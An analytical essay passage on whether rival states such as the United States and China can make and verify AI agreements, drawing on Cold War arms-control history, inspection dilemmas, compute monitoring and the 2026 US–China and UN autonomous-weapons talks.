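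The best evidence from a real war concerns warnings to pilots. According to The Washington Institute, an American general said that AI had cut the time needed to send threat information to aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The faster warnings probably saved lives, but they came after the war had begun and did nothing to prevent it.

AI's speed could also give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. If analysts need ten minutes to assess a warning and a launch order takes five minutes to carry out, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. AI that assessed the warning in one minute would give them 24. A government could order its forces to spend the extra nine minutes checking the warning, and would not need its rival's trust or agreement. But if it expected its missiles to be destroyed at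 any moment, it might fire sooner instead.

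## Can hostile states make and keep AI agreements?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit several kinds of weapon during the Cold War, often while one of them was at war. If AI is similar, states could limit it without first ending their wars. But most of the limits that lasted covered weapons each side could watch from a distance, and satellites cannot show what an AI model can do.

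### Agreements between rivals since 1946

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN for the control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous stages of nuclear work and send inspectors to look for secret projects. No state could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. Once this system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

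Baruch presented his plan less than a year after the two countries had won a war together, and neither was then fighting another state. So the absence of war was not enough to produce an agreement. Several later treaties succeeded in more violent times:

| Treaty | Wars at the time | How states checked it | Whether they kept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963: no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Vietnam, where the United States had military advisers | Each side's own sensors, such as seismographs and air samplers | Largely, though some underground tests leaked radioactive material abroad |
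| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: all members except five give up nuclear weapons | Vietnam, by then with about 500,000 American troops | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in countries without nuclear weapons | Mostly, but Iraq and Libya cheated, and North Korea left and built bombs |
| SALT I, 1972: caps on long-range missile launchers and missile defences | Vietnam | Satellites and other intelligence | Mostly, but the Soviet Union built a forbidden radar |
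| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: no biological weapons | Vietnam | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |

The Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam when President Nixon announced, on 8 May 1972, that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet supply ships used. On 26 May, he signed the SALT I arms control agreements with the Soviet Union in Moscow. This is strong evidence against the claim that states must fight less before they can agree on limits.

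Rivals can sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between the aims of reducing weapons, making the balance more stable and gaining an advantage over the other side. The Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the part of SALT I that limited missile defences. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Americans wrongly assume their opponents share their goals. The ABM Treaty suggests that a deal can work without shared goals, although a state that signs for its own advantage may leave once it no longer has one. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

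How hard a ban is to check also affects what states will include in it. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). A full ban required inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that August left out underground tests, and both carried out most of their nuclear tests afterwards. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons. An AI agreement that covered only the most visible work might similarly push developers towards work that is harder to see.

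The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on promises alone. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

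The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The convention is therefore poor evidence that a government would give up a technology it considers decisive.

### Agreements when the parties are fighting each other

The superpowers never fought a direct war that would have tested these treaties. Some limits have survived wars between the states that observed them, although Russell and Einstein expected states to break a ban on nuclear weapons as soon as they were at war. During the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas, and neither used it on the other's troops or cities, partly because each feared retaliation. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Russia and Ukraine each signed an agreement with Turkey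 and the UN to let ships carry Ukrainian grain across the Black Sea. Inspectors checked the ships near Istanbul, and almost 33 million tonnes left Ukraine before Russia withdrew from the agreement a year later.

Everyone would have noticed a gas attack at once, and inspectors could look inside each grain ship. But a state that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain months of progress before its enemy found out. The gas and grain cases therefore give little reason to expect an AI agreement to survive a war between the United States and China.

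A war can also damage an agreement between states that are not fighting each other. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the limits, but American inspectors could no longer check that it did. The treaty expired in February 2026. If China attacked a country that the United States was arming, inspections of AI could end just as quickly, even if both governments still wanted the limits.

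### Why inspections can make a deal harder

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely limit their arms because the inspections needed to verify an agreement can also expose military weaknesses. Fear of cheating is not enough to explain the rarity, since a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting its rival's inspectors in. But a visit to confirm that a military base has no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base. A workable agreement must reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a dangerous military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

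Suppose state B has promised state A not to build a new weapon, in return for concessions worth 1 to B. If B secretly tries to build it, it has a 10 per cent chance of success. The weapon would be worth 10 to B and the attempt costs 0.2, so B expects to gain 0.8 before counting any loss of concessions. B loses the concessions if A catches it before it succeeds, or if it does succeed, because it cannot hide the finished weapon.

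If A has a 50 per cent chance of catching an unfinished project, the cheating is discovered with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. B expects to lose 0.55 and gain 0.8, so it cheats. If A has an 80 per cent chance, B's expected loss rises to 0.82, which is more than the 0.8 it expects to gain, so it keeps its promise.

Now suppose A can get an 80 per cent chance of catching B cheating only by sending inspectors, who also learn where B's missiles are. A could then gain more by attacking B, so it would keep the deal only if it conceded less, say 0.7. B would lose at most 0.7 by cheating and expects to gain 0.8, so it would cheat even if A were certain to catch it.

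A deal is easier if both sides have more to lose without one. A serious common danger from AI could have this effect, because avoiding it would give the two sides more to share. If A could offer concessions worth 2, it would need only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of catching an unfinished project. The numbers are invented, but the example follows the structure of Coe and Vaynman's model.

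Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide. It feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections were too weak to convince the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and this doubt contributed to the war in 2003.

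Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each side could monitor by itself.

States did accept inspectors in the rare cases where they thought the visits would reveal little. In 1987, while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction and monitored factory gates. Destroying the missiles left fewer secrets about them for inspectors to learn.

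Governments can also complain about spying to avoid a deal they dislike for other reasons, so inspection may have been the real obstacle less often than the negotiating records suggest. But it is hard to explain the Iraqi case this way, because Iraq suffered greatly for keeping inspectors out even though it no longer had the weapons they were looking for.

### What outsiders could check about AI

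Daley applies this argument to a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing power and would let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop its run, so the agreement would provide warning without limiting how capable AI could become. Even this would require information of very different kinds:

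| What a rival wants to know | How it could find out | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many advanced chips a country has | Sales records and inventories of data centres | A country could hide chips or rent them abroad |
| How much power a data centre uses | Satellite images and electricity records | Power use does not reveal the purpose of the work |
| Whether a large training run is under way | Records that are hard to falsify, or chips that certify how their owner has used them | A developer could divide the run between sites or companies |
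| Which algorithms a developer is using | Access to its code and methods | Inspectors would learn its most valuable secrets |
| What a data centre is running | Detailed access to its work | Inspectors might also see customers' data or military projects |

Chips and electricity are the easiest parts of AI development to monitor. If each chip and its cooling needed 2 kilowatts, a data centre that drew 1 gigawatt could run about 500,000 chips. An observer would know roughly how much computing the site could do, but not whether it was training a new model, answering customers' questions or analysing intelligence.

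Chips that certify their own use could help states check compliance with an agreement. Daley describes cryptographic methods that could confirm how a chip was used without revealing the details of the training. A jointly run office would compare these certificates with the number of chips each country had declared, and ask for access if the figures did not match. Researchers have measured and reduced how much information such checks leak in six narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole country whose government was trying to defeat them.

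A limit based on training could also become outdated even if both sides obeyed it. Suppose developers must declare training runs that use more than 100 units of computing power, and training becomes three times more efficient each year. After two years, they could get the same result with about 11 units and would not have to declare the run. Some models also improve without a new training run when they use more computing power on each answer. The parties would have to lower the threshold regularly, which would bring more companies under the agreement and require more monitoring.

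Monitors also need to detect violations quickly, because they can't prevent a forbidden training run if they discover it only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue during training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties that both sides have agreed on beforehand.

Monitoring could help a rival. A series of certificates might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a government could gather its chips in a crisis. AI would make such clues easier to interpret, and a rival could store the records until it had better tools. A government that feared this would release less information, and its rival would then become more suspicious and ask for more access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

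American export controls give China a further reason for secrecy. A Chinese company that had obtained banned chips would not want American inspectors to count them, because the United States could use the count to find and close the gap in its controls. The United States could promise not to use the information that way, but China would have little reason to believe it. Counting chips could be easier if the two countries first agreed on which chips China may buy.

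Engineers alone cannot decide how much uncertainty about cheating is acceptable. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was difficult, and experts disagreed about how well it would work. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

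Governments and researchers could begin to reduce this uncertainty before they negotiate. During the Cold War, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, starting long before diplomats agreed on a complete test ban. AI researchers would have to move much faster if AGI arrives within ten years, as many expect. But two hostile governments could let their experts test similar methods for AI without committing to a limit on AI.

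### Could states keep military AI separate?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about monitoring frontier AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same, and because AI is part of so many activities that an inspector looking for one kind of activity would learn about many others.

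Critics of proposals for an "IAEA for AI" object that inspections could reveal both military plans and commercial secrets. IAEA inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But to verify what an AI model can do, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, training data and information about how its owners use it.

Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Later they put missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so each side could tell the other's weapons from its space programme. Governments could similarly run military AI on separate networks or different hardware, or add technical markers that civilian systems lack.

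An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on these standards. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and exclude other sellers from profitable markets. Vaynman and Volpe think an agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough, because other countries and private companies also have considerable AI capabilities.

Armies already have a reason to keep important systems on separate networks, because it protects those systems from hackers, so the proposal is more realistic than one that depends entirely on goodwill. However, a state could leave the markers off a secret weapon. The proposal also does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because an uncontrollable system could come from a civilian laboratory as easily as from a military one.

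Daley's proposal is more relevant to that danger, but it depends on methods that nobody has tested against a determined government. For now, rivals could probably verify that large data centres exist and roughly how big they are, but they could not reliably verify what the AI inside can do.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on any inspections. Each government has its own reasons to keep this promise, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war. But neither can confirm that the other is keeping it.

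Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Their May summit in Beijing led to a Board of Trade, through which each country has proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

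The two governments described the AI agreements in nearly the same words, although the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government mentioned any limit on AI development in its statement. China has supported international cooperation on AI since at least 2023, when it also opposed exclusive groups and unilateral measures that hold back other countries' AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative. That position rules out the terms many Americans would prefer, under which China would accept safety rules while the United States kept restricting China's access to chips.

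The incident channel could be useful even if the United States and China barely trust each other. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese officials mistook the attack for a deliberate one. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

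Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thinks an AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

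The United States and the Soviet Union created a similar hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misunderstanding each other's moves. American and Chinese channels have been less reliable, because China has refused contact when relations worsened, which is when the two countries most need to talk. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

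Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that he and Trump had looked together for "the right way" for their countries to deal with each other, as Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

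Bessent's wording leaves it unclear which military decisions require a human. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A rule for all military decisions would cover a drone that picks its own target, but a rule for major actions might cover only the order to start a campaign, after which thousands of drones could attack without further approval.

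TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide how much a person must do. Israeli intelligence officers said that during the war in Gaza, a person sometimes approved a target after about 20 seconds. An army that did this could keep a promise of human involvement while leaving most of the judgement to a machine.

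The Shenzhen agreement does not restrict how capable either country's AI may become. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, and his administration opposes what it calls burdensome international regulation of AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Analysts expected the new restrictions to test the improved relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

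Military contacts between the United States and China have continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that defence officials from both countries had met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications. Other officials met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The two militaries are still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because of disagreements within the Trump administration.

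Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was seeking "strategic stability" with China and insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. None of these talks required either country to disarm or settle their dispute over Taiwan.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible new rules. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the experts had not decided whether the rules should be legally binding.

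The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts now have two years to develop a set of rules and recommend whether to make them binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

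About 100 countries supported binding rules on killer robots within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention under which the talks were held has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. That would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out. A treaty without them might discourage arms sales and make autonomous attacks less acceptable, but it would not restrict the largest armies.

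China supports new rules on autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper for the talks it proposed to ban only those it called "unacceptable". It described these as lethal systems that work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill indiscriminately, and can teach themselves behaviour their users did not expect. A drone that its operators could switch off might therefore remain legal even if it chose every target itself.

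A binding treaty would still be hard to verify. The same drone may be able to fly under remote control or attack by itself, depending on its software. An inspector who examined it could not know which software it would run later. Records of each attack could show whether a person had approved it, but they would also reveal how an army chooses its targets, so few armies would share them with an enemy.

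### From pledges to verified limits

The recent agreements on AI are pledges, talks or plans for further talks:

| Agreement | What the parties promised | What they would need for a verified limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | People will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | A way to check how nuclear command systems work |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI | Something to limit |
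| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | To communicate about AI incidents | A limit on AI, and a duty to report violations of it |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Humans will be involved in military decisions | Definitions, and records of who approved each action |
| UN mandate, November 2026 | To develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years | Binding rules and a way to enforce them |

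A pledge can still change what a government does. An official who objects to giving an AI control of nuclear weapons can point to the 2024 statement, and the incident channel could prevent unnecessary retaliation. But the Soviet biological programme is a reason not to depend on an unverified promise to give up something a government badly wants.

The pledges about human control are probably the hardest to turn into verified limits. Inspectors would have to watch military command systems at work, and a rival that understood those systems could learn how to disable them. Large data centres would be a better place to start, because they are hard to hide and counting their chips reveals much less than inspecting what the chips are used for.

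Better verification will help only if both governments want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about nuclear weapons, and it also applies to AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models consistently test behind American ones, but Qian found that fear of China depends on much more than the measured gap. If so, even perfect information about Chinese data centres might not persuade Washington to accept a limit.

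Social unrest or a change in a country's leadership can make arms control possible between enemies, according to New Books Network's page on Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Whether an AI agreement is possible may therefore depend more on domestic politics in the United States and China than on how many wars other states are fighting.
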